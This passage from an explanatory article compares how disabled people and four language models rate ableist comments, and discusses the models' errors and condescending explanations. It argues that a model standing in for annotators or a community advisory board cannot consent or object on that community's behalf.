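| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| GPT-4 | 6.28 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Gemini | 5.32 | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| Claude | 6.50 | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| Llama | 6.91 | 7.34 | 3.21 |

On the ableist comments, GPT-4 and Llama came closer to disabled people's average ableism score than non-disabled people did, so a team choosing between a non-disabled rater and one of these two models might reasonably have picked the model. But Gemini scored these comments far lower than disabled people did, and Claude scored them higher.

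The averages also hide large errors on single comments. Disabled people rated "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" 9.67 for toxicity, while GPT-4 rated it 3.80. Another comment objected to a slur against people with dwarfism. Disabled people rated the comment 1.33 for ableism, but Claude rated it 6.6, so a moderation program that relied on Claude might have removed it. The comparison was slightly unfair to the models, because only the human raters received definitions of toxicity and ableism.

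Another 40 disabled people assessed the models' explanations and often found them vague, clinical or condescending. Gemini's explanation called a prayer for God to take away someone's wheelchair "extremely malicious". One participant thought that people who say this may not realise that someone can need a wheelchair permanently. Phutane and colleagues report that participants wanted explanations to teach the writer something.

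Wang and colleagues ran their models in mid-2023, and Phutane and colleagues used models from 2024. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so neither study shows what a model from late 2026 would get wrong. Wang and colleagues expect the two problems they describe to last as long as developers keep training models on online text in the same way, but someone would need to test that prediction on newer models.

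### What a stand-in cannot do

The case for using models in place of people is strongest when the work harms the people doing it. For example, a model could have labelled most of the worst posts for the Sudanese annotators and left them a small sample to check. Wang and colleagues accept preventing such harm as a possible reason to use models, along with running pilot studies and projects that couldn't afford human participants. Models can also be more accurate than human strangers, as they were at identifying the emotions that people had labelled in their own posts.

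The main objection would still apply to a perfectly accurate model. Nobody in the community has authorised the model to consent for them. If it outputs "I refuse", the team can reword the instructions and rerun it until it outputs "I agree". It won't have to live with the system, and it can't complain to a newspaper or sue the developer when the team breaks a promise. Wang and colleagues cite a warning that once predicting people's decisions takes little effort, letting them decide for themselves will start to seem burdensome.

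Many human annotators have little say in the systems they label data for. Replacing a crowdworker with a model takes away income and perhaps some knowledge, but no community loses its say in the system, because it never had one. Replacing an advisory board of young people from Chicago would be much worse, even if a model could predict every vote, because the board's members can change their minds and object in public.

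A team could therefore use models for routine labels while community members decide whether to build the system, what it is used for and which categories it uses. Community members would still need to label a sample of posts before seeing the models' answers, so that they didn't simply confirm those answers.
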